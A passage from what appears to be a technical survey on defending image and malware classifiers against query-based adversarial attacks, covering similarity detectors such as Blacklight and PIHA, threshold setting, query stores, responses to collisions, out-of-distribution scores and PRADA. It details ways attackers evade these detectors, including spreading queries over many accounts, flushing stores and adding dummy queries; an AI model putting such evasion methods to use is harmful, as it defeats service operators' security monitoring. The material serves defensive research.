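| Values | 12, 60, 130, 210, 220, 90, 30, 148 | 15, 57, 133, 207, 223, 93, 27, 151 | 200, 180, 120, 70, 40, 20, 110, 240 |
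| Codes (q = 50) | 0 1 2 4 4 1 0 2 | 0 1 2 4 4 1 0 3 | 4 3 2 1 0 0 2 4 |
| Segments | 012, 124, 244, 441, 410, 102 | 012, 124, 244, 441, 410, 103 | 432, 321, 210, 100, 002, 024 |
| Hashes | 37, 81, 92, 15, 64, 58 | 37, 81, 92, 15, 64, 73 | 22, 89, 46, 70, 95, 31 |
| Fingerprint | 92, 81, 64, 58 | 92, 81, 73, 64 | 95, 89, 70, 46 |
| Shared with stored query | – | 3 (collision) | 0 (no collision) |

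The attacker shifted every value by 3, but only the last one, which went from 148 to 151, crossed into a new code. This changed one segment in six, and three of the four hashes still match.

In a real image, the longer windows make Blacklight much more sensitive than this. If every value moves by s levels, up or down at random, each has a chance of about s/q of changing its code. A segment survives only if none of its w codes changes, so the share of segments that survive is roughly

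(1 − s/q)^w

With the usual settings, a shift of a quarter of a level leaves about 90% of the segments unchanged, a shift of one level leaves 67%, and a shift of two levels leaves 44%. A match needs just over half of the fingerprint, so a two-level shift would on average be slightly too large to match, although a viewer would almost certainly miss it. Blacklight therefore detects near-copies, which standard attacks send in large numbers.

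Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image-classification tasks, and it detected all of them before they succeeded. It detected seven of them after 2 to 8 queries on average and flagged at least 96.8% of their queries. It took 18 to 42 queries to detect the eighth, Boundary Attack, and on three of the tasks it flagged only about 64% of that attack's queries. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

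Most of these attacks do well without a defence. HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, succeeded on all the CIFAR-10 images, with an average of 1,205 queries. But the label-only version of NES succeeded on just 1% of images of handwritten digits and 20% of ImageNet images, so reducing its success to zero is weaker evidence that a defence works.

### Hashes that tolerate visible changes

Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash gives similar codes to images that look similar. *PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) proposed a detector built on such a hash. As Feng and colleagues describe it, PIHA first applies a low-pass filter, which blurs the image slightly and removes much of the fine noise that attacks add. It then converts the red, green and blue values into a colour system that separates brightness from colour, divides the image into blocks, and computes a hash from the local binary patterns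 in each block.

In its standard form, a local binary pattern records whether each of a pixel's eight neighbours is at least as bright as the pixel itself. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and its neighbours have 104, 98, 97, 110, 120, 101, 95 and 99, the pattern is 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 0. Brightening the whole image by 25 levels leaves every comparison, and therefore the pattern, unchanged unless some values reach the top of the scale. In Blacklight's version, the same change would give about half the values a new code and leave practically no segment of 20 intact. Local binary patterns are less stable in flat areas such as a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are almost equally bright and a change of one or two levels can reverse a comparison.

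PIHA compares hashes by counting the positions at which they differ. Like Blacklight, it uses a single store for all users and rejects a query if the nearest stored query is too close. Choi and colleagues claimed that PIHA could withstand attackers who alter images to disguise their queries, as Li and colleagues had claimed for Blacklight. Feng and colleagues later defeated all three detectors with adaptive attacks, so the early results for the three measures are now mainly of historical interest.

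### Legitimate queries that look alike

A similarity measure can work as intended and still flag legitimate customers. The encoder learns to place an image next to a slightly shifted copy of itself, and two successive frames from a customer's surveillance camera can differ by only a slight shift.

The tolerance of perceptual hashes causes the same problem. Li and colleagues tried a perceptual hash called dhash in place of Blacklight's own fingerprints, and it wrongly flagged more than 10% of a set of Flickr photographs and 67% of a set of video frames. With its own fingerprints, Blacklight had a false-positive rate of 0.37% on a million ImageNet photographs, an average of 0.37% on Flickr photographs that shared a keyword, such as "snail" or "teapot", and 1.74% on frames from videos of celebrities.

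Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates before they calculated Blacklight's false-positive rates for Flickr and the videos. Each set of 80,000 Flickr photographs contained an average of 1,036 duplicates, more than three times the number of photographs that Blacklight wrongly flagged. Of the 587,137 video frames, 33,227 were duplicates. A real service would receive such duplicates, and Blacklight would flag them all because their fingerprints are identical. Counting them would raise the false-positive rates to about 1.7% for Flickr and 7% for the videos.

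Fixed cameras are harder still, because the background doesn't move. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang tested Blacklight on sequences of 50 queries. The table shows how many of the 100 sequences in each category Blacklight flagged. The tuned version uses the settings that gave the highest overall accuracy in their search.

| Type of sequence | Default, CIFAR-10 | Tuned, CIFAR-10 | Default, ImageNet | Tuned, ImageNet |
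|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 | 53 | 100 | 41 |
| Randomly chosen images | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| One image with random noise added | 97 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

These figures look far worse than the 1.74% for celebrity videos, but part of the difference comes from counting whole sequences instead of single frames. If each frame independently had a 1.74% chance of a false alarm, 58% of 50-frame sequences would contain at least one. The tuned version cleared every legitimate sequence because it was less sensitive, and it missed around half of the attacks or more. Similarity alone could not separate the camera's queries from the attacker's at either setting, so Lee and colleagues add a second test based on the classifier's answers. A false alarm does more harm if the defender closes an account than if it rejects one query.

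### Fast measures that approximate a slower one

An attacker can also exploit the difference between the similarity a designer has in mind and the quantity the detector computes. Lee and colleagues call these the intended and the approximated similarity functions. They define the intended distance between two images x and y as

D(x, y) = min d(x′, y′)

where x′ is any small window of x, y′ is any window of y of the same size, and d is a distance such as L2. Two images are close if any part of one resembles any part of the other, so an attacker can't hide a repeated object by moving it or changing its surroundings. But comparing all pairs of windows takes too long. The approximated distance, D̂, is therefore the smallest distance among a sample of r windows from each image.

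D̂ can never be smaller than D, because a sample can't contain a closer pair than the closest one there is. It can be much larger if the sample misses the windows that match. For an image with N windows, of which α have a closest match in the other image, Lee and colleagues estimate the chance of missing all of them as

((N − r) / N)^α

With N = 200 and r = 45, this is about 78% for one match, 8% for ten, and practically zero for fifty. Sampling is therefore reliable only for images that match in many places.

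The estimate treats the sampling as a single draw. This suits Blacklight, because identical segments have identical hashes and so tend to enter both fingerprints together. If the detector drew segments from the two images independently, it would have to draw both members of a matching pair to find the match, and it would miss more often.

Hashing widens the gap further. Two segments that differ in a single code are nearly identical by any ordinary distance, yet their hashes are as different as those of unrelated segments. Lee and colleagues call a pair of images an (ε, δ)-adversarial example on the metric if

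D(x, x′) ≤ ε but D̂(x, x′) ≥ δ

with ε small and δ large. The images are close in the intended sense, but the detector treats them as far apart. This resembles an ordinary adversarial example, except that the attacker has fooled the measure of similarity instead of the classifier.

Their bound limits the average error over random samples, but an attacker looks for the pairs on which the approximation is worst. A hash that agrees with the intended distance on thousands of ordinary image pairs may therefore still be easy to evade. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this by evading Blacklight while it used its recommended settings and had its salt switched on. Keeping the random choices secret makes such pairs harder to find, but Blacklight's salt was not enough to prevent the evasion.

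The intended distance, D, can be a poor choice even when it is approximated perfectly. For example, two unrelated photographs that both contain a patch of plain black have a distance of zero under D. Practical detectors reduce this problem by requiring several windows to match.

### Moving a measure to another type of data

Hooda and colleagues observe that designers usually pick the representation and the threshold by hand, based on what works well in experiments. A defender who applies the same measure to text or programs therefore has to repeat the experiments, often after rebuilding the representation.

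A learned encoder needs new positive pairs for malware because a program has no brightness to adjust. The alterations that matter are those an attacker can make without breaking the program, such as adding code that never runs. Feng and colleagues describe IIoT-SDA, a malware detector for industrial devices that arranges a program's bytes in a grid and trains a new encoder on them. IIoT-SDA uses 11 neighbours, while Chen and colleagues used 50. For their text version of Blacklight, Li and colleagues first replace each word with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They also use shorter windows and smaller fingerprints because sentences contain less data than images.

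The defender should then compare the distances between successive queries in attacks that work on the new data with the distances between legitimate queries. The attacks should include some that spread their queries out, and the legitimate queries should be kept in order of arrival, with duplicates left in. The measure is useful only if the attack distances are clearly smaller. For a fast measure, the defender should also compute the intended distance on a sample and look for pairs that are close by the intended distance but far apart by the fast one.

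With the malware features described earlier, Blacklight's fingerprints could make two unrelated programs look more alike than an attacker's consecutive queries. Suppose two unrelated programs from different customers each have 60 of 10,000 possible features, with none in common. Both lists are mostly zeros, so the programs differ at only 120 positions, or 1.2%. If those positions are scattered at random and every difference changes a code, about 0.988²⁰ ≈ 79% of the 20-feature segments are the same in both. The attacker in the earlier example adds 400 features between one query and the next, which changes 4% of the positions and leaves only 0.96²⁰ ≈ 44% of the segments the same.

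On average, the fingerprints of the two unrelated programs would share nearly 40 of their 50 hashes, and those of the attacker's two queries would share a little over 20. With the usual threshold of 25, Blacklight would reject the second customer's program and let the attacker's query through. Li and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with handwritten digits, and widened the window from 20 values to 50 because so much of each image is black. A wider window would not help here, because the unrelated programs would still share more segments than the attacker's two queries, so any threshold that rejected the attacker's query would also reject the second customer's program.

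## Setting the threshold, the query history and the response

Even with a measure that separates attack queries from legitimate ones, the defender has to decide how close two queries must be to count as a collision, which past queries the detector should search, and how to respond to a collision. These decisions depend on one another, because the harsher the response, the fewer false alarms the defender can tolerate.

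### Choosing a threshold from legitimate traffic

Defenders usually choose an acceptable false-positive rate and derive the threshold from it. Li and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on how much the images in the classifier's training data differ. Recorded traffic is a better guide because it includes duplicates and camera stills. The defender replays it in its original order, records each query's distance to the nearest earlier one, and sorts the distances. With 100,000 queries and a target of 0.2%, the threshold is the 200th smallest distance.

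The recording may already contain an attack. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 queries came from an unnoticed attack and lie closer together than any legitimate queries do. The 200 smallest distances then all come from the attack, and the resulting threshold would flag only a fifth of the attack's queries if someone repeated it.

A short recording also makes a low false-alarm rate hard to estimate. At a true rate of 0.01%, 10,000 queries produce one false alarm on average, too few to distinguish that rate from 0.03%. Even if n independent queries produce no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Camera stills arrive in long runs and are not independent, so the defender needs more traffic than this rule suggests.

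The threshold must also allow for a full store. If two legitimate queries match with probability p, and matches are independent, a new query matches at least one of N stored queries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.2% and only 1,000 stored queries, the false-alarm rate is already 86%. To keep the rate at 0.2% with a million stored queries, p must be about one in 500 million. A threshold that the defender tuned on a nearly empty store can therefore produce far too many alarms a few hours later.

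### The trade-off between detection and false positives

A higher threshold flags more attack queries but also more legitimate ones. Hooda and colleagues looked for a mathematical limit on how good this trade-off can be.

They begin with a toy detector that rounds every value of the input to the nearest whole number and flags a query if all the rounded values match those of an earlier query. Natural images are scattered around whole-number points, with a separate point for each image. This favours the defender, because it keeps natural images apart. The false-positive rate α_fp is the chance that an image strays far enough from its own point to round to a different one. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to each value, and the detection rate α_det is the chance that the noisy copy still rounds to the same values as the original. For an input with a single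 value,

α_det ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) · (1 − α_fp)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the first bracket is the chance that the noise exceeds half a unit. With a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the detection rate can be at most 95% for β = 0.25, 68% for β = 0.5 and 38% for β = 1.

For an input with d values, Hooda and colleagues raise the first bracket to the power d. This gives the chance that every value moves by more than half a unit, although one such move is enough to avoid a collision. Their bound still holds, but for a CIFAR-10 image it allows practically 100% detection at all three noise levels. Using the chance that at least one value moves that far, the limit at β = 0.25 is 95% for a single value but about 0.2% for the image.

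Their second result covers more general detectors. It assumes that the feature extractor h stretches or shrinks distances only within fixed limits:

K_L‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U‖x₁ − x₂‖

A noisy copy x + δ collides with x only if its features lie within τ of the original's, so the noise δ can be no longer than τ/K_L. The false-positive rate in turn limits τ. Natural images must lie further apart than τ/K_U with probability at least 1 − α_fp, since any closer pair would collide. By Markov's inequality, that probability is at most the average distance M between natural images divided by τ/K_U. Hence τ ≤ K_U·M/(1 − α_fp), and

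α_det ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α_fp) )

The bound barely restricts a real detector. Suppose, for illustration, that two unrelated CIFAR-10 images lie 15 apart on average and that K_U = K_L. Noise on such an image has a length of about β√3,072 ≈ 55β. At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the bound allows nearly perfect detection until β approaches 0.27, or 69 of the 255 levels, which is enough noise to obscure the picture. Raising the false-positive rate to 1% moves the limit on the noise's length only from 15.03 to 15.15. The bound doesn't restrict hashing detectors at all, because if two different images have the same fingerprint, K_L must be zero and the limit on detection becomes 100%.

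The experiments are more useful to a defender than the theorem. Hooda and colleagues varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA and measured false positives on up to a million images from ImageNet and from TinyImages, the collection that CIFAR-10 comes from. They measured detection on noisy copies of 100 images. Every gain in detection brought more false positives, and stronger noise made this trade-off worse. PIHA did better than Blacklight on TinyImages, but both did badly on ImageNet once β exceeded 0.01, or about two and a half levels. The theorem becomes restrictive only at much stronger noise.

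Stronger noise also hurts the attacker. When Hooda and colleagues followed directions estimated with larger β, the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong it is) rose less. They also give a theorem, but it concerns the length of the estimated gradient, so the experiment is better evidence that the direction gets worse. A strict threshold can therefore make an attack less efficient even when the attacker avoids every collision.

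### How many alarms come from attacks

At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, a million legitimate queries produce 2,000 false alarms. If the detector also flags every query in a 1,000-query attack, only a third of the 3,000 alarms come from the attack. The table varies the other assumptions but still assumes perfect detection.

| Legitimate queries | False-positive rate | False alarms | Attack queries | Share of alarms from the attack |
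|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.2% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |

Feng and colleagues measured the 0.9% rate after raising Blacklight's threshold. The second row matters more as attacks improve, because an efficient attack leaves fewer traces among the same number of false alarms. A defender who receives a million queries a day and can investigate 100 false alarms needs a false-alarm rate no higher than 0.01%.

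Counting alarms by account helps if the attacker uses only one account. A thousand alarms from one customer stand out against 2,000 spread over the rest, although a customer with a fixed camera may look just as suspicious. If the attacker divides the queries among 500 accounts, each produces two alarms and none stands out.

### One history per account or one for everyone

Keeping a separate query history for each account reduces false alarms for honest customers. Two people who upload the same popular photograph aren't matched with each other, and each history stays small, which keeps accidental matches rare. But a detector that compares queries only within an account cannot detect an attack that moves between accounts. Security researchers call multiple accounts controlled by one person Sybil accounts, and Li and colleagues cite measurement studies that found them common in online attacks.

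Under the 50-neighbour rule of Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector, an attacker can make roughly 50 queries from each new account before being detected. Feng and colleagues counted how many accounts six standard attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier would need. Square needed two, SurFree (a label-only attack that searches random directions) needed three, and HopSkipJumpAttack needed the most, at 21. At least 98% of the attacks succeeded. The counts include one account that the attacker uses up to learn what kind of query store the defence has. The 2019 estimate of hundreds or thousands of accounts therefore no longer holds, mainly because attacks now need fewer queries.

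Requiring fewer neighbours to raise an alarm would not restore much protection. If the detector raised the alarm after ten queries, an attacker could spread Square's 67 queries over seven accounts, and the false alarm rate would rise. A service that checks each customer's identity or signs a contract with each one is better protected, because an attacker may struggle to get even three accounts.

With a shared store, attackers can't hide similar queries by spreading them across accounts, but the store has to hold everyone's queries. If each of Blacklight's 50 hashes takes 32 bytes, as in SHA-256, a fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes and a million fingerprints take 1.6 gigabytes, compared with about 150 gigabytes for a million ImageNet-sized images. Storage is manageable but not unlimited, and Li and colleagues propose emptying the store every day or two and changing the secret salt at the same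 time.

An attacker can wait for the defender to clear the query history before continuing. According to Feng and colleagues, Blacklight's designers calculated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker paused after each collision until the store was empty, which is consistent with about 1,100 queries at one a day. At the same pace, the newer score-based attacks, with medians of 50 to 116 queries, would take seven weeks to four months. Whether that delay is enough protection depends on the attacker's purpose and how often the defender retrains the classifier.

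A store that discards its oldest entries instead of resetting has no fixed schedule to exploit, but an attacker can push old queries out by sending unrelated ones. Feng and colleagues put typical prices at $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so flushing a store of a million entries would cost at least $1,000 each time. On a busy service, legitimate traffic also pushes out old entries, so the attacker pays for fewer queries.

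Sharing the store also lets customers affect one another. If the service rejects a photograph the first time a customer submits it, that customer learns that somebody else has probably submitted something very similar. That could matter for medical scans or confidential documents. Someone who can guess what a competitor will submit can also send it first, and the competitor's query will then match the stored copy.

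### Responding to a collision

Rejecting the query is the mildest response, and Li and colleagues chose it for Blacklight because an honest customer loses only one answer to a false alarm. But the customer can't get that answer by resubmitting the query, because the store now holds an identical copy. Rejection works only if the detector flags most of an attack's queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector flags about 2% of them, because it clears its history after each alarm. When Li and colleagues used it to reject flagged queries and let the attacker continue, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded.

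The share of queries a detector rejects is only a rough guide to protection. If any query can replace any other, an attacker who needs 1,000 answers has to send about 1,020 queries when the detector rejects 2% of them, 2,800 when it rejects 64%, and 100,000 when it rejects 99%. But some queries matter more than others. Boundary Attack never succeeded against Blacklight, even on the tasks where Blacklight flagged only about 64% of the attack's queries.

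Closing the account is a stronger deterrent where accounts are expensive. But a service that has 2,000 false alarms a day and bans accounts after a single alarm could lose up to 2,000 customers a day. It could wait for several alarms before banning an account, but that gives the attacker more queries per account.

Both responses show the attacker that a collision has occurred, which reveals something about the threshold and about how the defence keeps its query history. Feng and colleagues describe a test in which the attacker sends one image repeatedly until the defence reacts, then sends it once from a new account. If the defence reacts again, the accounts share a query history.

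A fixed answer conceals more. If a malware filter returned "malware" for every flagged program, an attacker who tried many small variations would not learn which changes help evade detection. But the attacker can expose the rule by submitting a harmless program twice and seeing the second copy labelled malware. A developer who scans two versions of the same program would also see the second labelled malware, and would have no reason to suspect the detector. A classifier that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object has no comparably safe label.

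The service could instead repeat the answer it gave to the matching stored query. This suits cameras, because successive stills usually deserve the same label, and an exact duplicate gets the answer the classifier would have given it. The service should copy only answers that came directly from the classifier. If it also copies copied answers, an attacker can start from a mislabelled image and move towards the original in steps small enough that each query matches the one before, and every query, including the original, will get the wrong label.

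Random answers make it harder for an attacker to see where collisions begin, but Feng and colleagues point out that the attacker could detect the randomness from the distribution of responses. They also note a worse problem, which is that sending the same image twice may produce a wrong label. With ten classes and a uniformly random label, this happens 90% of the time. A malware filter that answered at random would pass a resubmitted malicious program half the time, and five resubmissions would give a 97% chance of at least one "benign" verdict. Honest customers would also get wrong answers without warning.

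Li and colleagues also considered answers designed to mislead the attacker, but expected them to need much more computation and record-keeping. Some defences avoid the record-keeping by altering the answers to all queries. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, 2022) changes the scores so that score-based attacks search in the wrong direction. In one test on CIFAR-10, the classifier was 80.59% accurate under the Square attack with 2,500 queries, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defence, and the changes did not reduce its ordinary accuracy. This method does not help a service that returns only labels, since it has no scores to alter. Adding random noise to every input can hinder label-only attacks as well, but *Closing the Gap* notes that it inevitably lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, which affects every customer.

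### What a query costs the attacker

The response determines what a collision costs. Under rejection it costs the price of a query and the missing answer, while under a ban it costs an account. Content that the classifier labels as bad can bring penalties even without a similarity detector, so Debenedetti and colleagues express the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_bad · c_bad

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_bad is the number that the classifier labels as bad, c₀ is the basic cost of a query, and c_bad is the extra cost of a bad verdict. They ran six label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier and treated each image's original label as the bad one. Between 50% and 84% of the queries received it.

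Much of the saving in their own attacks comes from replacing the binary search for the decision boundary. Suppose the search covers 1,000 positions between an image the classifier accepts and the original, which it blocks. A binary search takes about ten queries, and on average half of them get a bad verdict. An attacker who starts at the accepted image and moves one position at a time needs up to 1,000 queries but gets only one bad verdict. A compromise is to take large steps until the first bad verdict, go back one large step, and continue in small steps. This takes at most about 63 queries, two of which get a bad verdict.

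Debenedetti and colleagues tested the idea on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reach a visible but tolerable level of distortion, an existing attack, RayS, needed 225 queries, 172 of which got bad verdicts. Their version needed 311 queries but got only 79 bad verdicts. Under Facebook's published rules, seven violations led to a one-day restriction. At seven bad verdicts per account, RayS would use 25 accounts and the new version 12. The 311 queries would cost 47 cents at $1.50 per thousand, so nearly all the expense would come from the accounts.

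One estimate, based on Facebook's and Twitter's rules, is that a bad verdict hurts an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query. This is an educated guess, because platforms publish few details of how they filter content. The commercial detector imposed no such penalty during the test.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that these savings do not take similarity detection into account. The slow search sends many near-duplicates, each a thousandth of the way from the last, which is the pattern a similarity detector is built to flag. A defender who uses both kinds of monitoring can add a third term to the formula, Q_coll · c_coll, for collisions. The attacker then has to balance bad verdicts against collisions, since smaller steps lead to fewer bad verdicts but more collisions.

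A defender can penalize bad verdicts only where submitting bad content is a violation. Customers of a malware scanner have good reason to submit malicious files regularly, so a "malware" verdict brings an attacker no extra penalty, and the defender has to rely on the penalty for collisions.

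## Deciding whether out-of-distribution detection applies

Similarity detection misses zero-query attacks and attackers who keep their queries far enough apart. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could still flag both, but only if their queries look unusual.

Such a detector gives each input x a score S(x) that should be high for normal data, and flags x if S(x) is below a threshold τ. Researchers usually evaluate a score by its AUROC, the probability that a random normal input scores higher than a random abnormal one. An AUROC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than guessing.

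### Scores for a single query

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. The classifier computes a number zₖ, called a logit, for each class k, and converts the logits into probabilities. The score is the largest probability:

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x), where pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 6, 1 and 0 give the same confidence, 0.99, as logits of 9, 4 and 3, because confidence depends only on the differences between logits. A variant called the energy score, log Σ exp(zₖ), is 6.0 for the first set and 9.0 for the second.

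A classifier's confidence is a poor signal for detecting finished adversarial examples, because the attacker can keep modifying an input until the classifier assigns high confidence to the wrong label. Confidence is better suited to detecting the queries an attacker sends while searching for an adversarial example. Label-only attacks send most of their queries near the decision boundary. At the boundary, the two leading classes have equal probabilities, so confidence cannot exceed 0.5. However, ambiguous photographs from legitimate users also receive low confidence.

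The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), uses the features f(x) that the network computes in its inner layers, which differ from the input features the classifier receives. The defender averages f over the training inputs of each class c to get a mean μ_c, and estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the negative distance to the nearest class:

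S(x) = −min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which normal data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the mean along the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, while one 2 units away along the second has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. The method assumes that each class is normally distributed. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) supports this assumption by noting that classifying images by this distance works about as well as, or better than, using the network's usual output.

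Density scores estimate how common inputs like x are. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested compares x with the set X_t of training inputs that share its predicted label t:

S(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ exp(−‖f(x) − f(s)‖² / σ²), summed over all s in X_t

Each training input close to x adds almost 1 to the sum, and each distant one adds almost 0. σ sets how near an input must be to count as close.

However, an input can have high density without being typical. If an input consists of 3,072 independent values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where all the values are zero, but practically every sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 away from that point. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises this objection and adds that typicality has several definitions, and the choice between them can be arbitrary. The problem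 also occurs with real images. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) used a model's likelihoods to separate clean photographs from corrupted ones and got an AUROC of 25.8%, which means the corrupted photograph had the higher likelihood in about three out of four pairs.

The fourth score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input with an encoder E and rebuilds it with a decoder D:

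S(x) = −‖x − D(E(x))‖

If the defender trains an autoencoder only on normal data, it should rebuild normal inputs well and others badly. But a small perturbation hardly affects the reconstruction error. Suppose the error on a typical CIFAR-10 image is 3, and an attacker shifts each value by two levels, a perturbation of length 0.43 that the autoencoder filters out completely. Unless the shift lines up with the existing error, the total becomes √(3² + 0.43²) ≈ 3.03. The error varies by far more than that between ordinary images.

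### Tests on a stream of queries

A test on a stream judges several queries from one client together. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) built the best-known example, *PRADA*, to defend against model extraction, in which an attacker collects the classifier's answers and trains a copy on them, for instance to use as the substitute model in a zero-query attack.

PRADA keeps a set of the client's earlier queries for each predicted label. For each new query, PRADA records the distance to the nearest stored query with the same label. It adds the query to the set only if that distance is above a limit, the mean minus one standard deviation of the nearest-neighbour distances within the set. PRADA therefore records distances for near-copies without storing the queries themselves.

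Once the list D has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards those more than three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely a set of numbers follows a normal distribution:

W(D) = (Σ aᵢd₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, d̄ is the mean, and the constants aᵢ depend on where sorted values from a normal distribution are expected to fall. W is close to 1 for normally distributed values, and PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold δ. For three values, the constants are −1/√2, 0 and 1/√2. Distances of 4, 5 and 6 give W = 1, while 4, 4 and 6 give W = 0.75, the lowest W possible for three values.

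Juuti and colleagues base the test on the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space are nearly normally distributed, and they expect the same of honest queries. An attacker's synthetic queries lie a chosen step from earlier ones, so their distances cluster around a few values. PRADA therefore requires only a suitable distance measure, not a description of the training data, and a defender can apply it to malware as well as images.

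In tests on handwritten digits with δ = 0.96, PRADA detected two extraction attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after they switched from natural to synthetic images. It detected a third attack, which began with random images, after 5,560 queries. No honest client triggered an alarm. PRADA did worse on traffic signs. At δ = 0.87 it raised no false alarms but missed an attack whose large steps produced distances similar to those of honest queries. At δ = 0.94 it detected that attack after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms on series of 30 photographs of one sign, taken as a car approached it.

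PRADA also misses other attacks. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 synthetic queries to a digit classifier. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who copies a CIFAR-10 classifier by sending it images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. PRADA had an AUROC of 41.8%, worse than guessing. This is unsurprising, since the distances between unrelated photographs can look ordinary whichever collection they come from.

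According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA is better suited to the search for an adversarial example, because that search combines natural starting images with synthetic variants. But an attacker who knows δ can add dummy queries to restore the normal shape. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes three to ten times as many dummy queries as the attack itself uses, for instance 14,274 for an attack of 1,600. At $1.50 per thousand queries, those dummies cost about $21. The estimate is a lower bound, because the researchers calculated the distances an attacker would need but did not produce images with those distances, and simple dummies made from random noise did not work.

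Mei and colleagues propose a different stream test. It keeps the inner-layer features of an account's latest queries, groups them by predicted class, and compares each group's mean and covariance with those of the training data. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a window of eight queries separated the attacker from honest users perfectly, while the classifier's confidence on single queries had an AUROC of 89.1%. Averaging over several queries helps when all of them are slightly unusual.

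However, the method assumes that honest queries resemble the training data more than the attacker's do. A query attack that starts from an ordinary photograph of a dog breaks this assumption, because the near-copies it submits are still photographs of a dog. The near-copies vary less than the training images, which would raise the measured difference, but honest queries made up of stills from a fixed camera would raise it for the same reason.

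### Whether adversarial examples are atypical

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study is the most direct test of the assumption that adversarial examples look abnormal. They took ten detectors from seven papers and ran them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Nine judge single images and one judges a set. Their basic attack finds an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

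where ℓ is a penalty that falls as the classifier comes to prefer the attacker's chosen label, and c balances the penalty against the size of the change. To evade a detector as well, they added a second penalty or built the detector into the first. For the density score, the second penalty was max(−log S(x′) − κ, 0), with κ chosen so that it vanished once x′ scored at least as high as half of the training images.

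The table gives the results. "Distortion" is the average L2 distance from the original, which was 2.05 on MNIST without a defence.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | 98.5% detected on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% detected at 40% false positives | Every attack succeeded; MNIST distortion 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines images | 98% accurate on MNIST | Every attack succeeded; MNIST distortion 2.31 |
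| Network that examines inner layers | 81% detected at 28% false positives (CIFAR-10) | Evaded; distortion rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, no difference on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Classifier restricted to the main components | Not applicable | Easier to fool than an ordinary unprotected network |
| Principal components of inner layers | 62% detected at 37% false positives (MNIST) | No special attack needed |
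| Statistical test on a set of images | No difference found | No special attack needed |
| Density of inner-layer features | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded; MNIST distortion 3.81 |
| Disagreement between randomised networks | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeeded; MNIST distortion 3.68 |
| Blurring before classification | Removed 80% of low-confidence examples | Evaded with no extra distortion |

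Grosse and colleagues had used the statistical test to detect differences from as few as 50 inputs. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, it detected no difference in 100 MNIST images or in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The density score failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals.

One detection method appeared to work, but its success depended on the dataset. Principal component analysis expresses an image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The last patterns contributed far more to adversarial digits than to natural ones. Those patterns consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST, and the attack had made them slightly lighter. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

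The randomised detector was the hardest to defeat. It switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the outputs vary. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first attack tailored to it, and Carlini and Wagner succeeded only after changing the penalty to an average over many randomised networks. An evaluation that stopped at the first attack would have greatly overstated the detector's protection. The detector still forced attackers to use about five times as much distortion on CIFAR-10, but the changes remained invisible.

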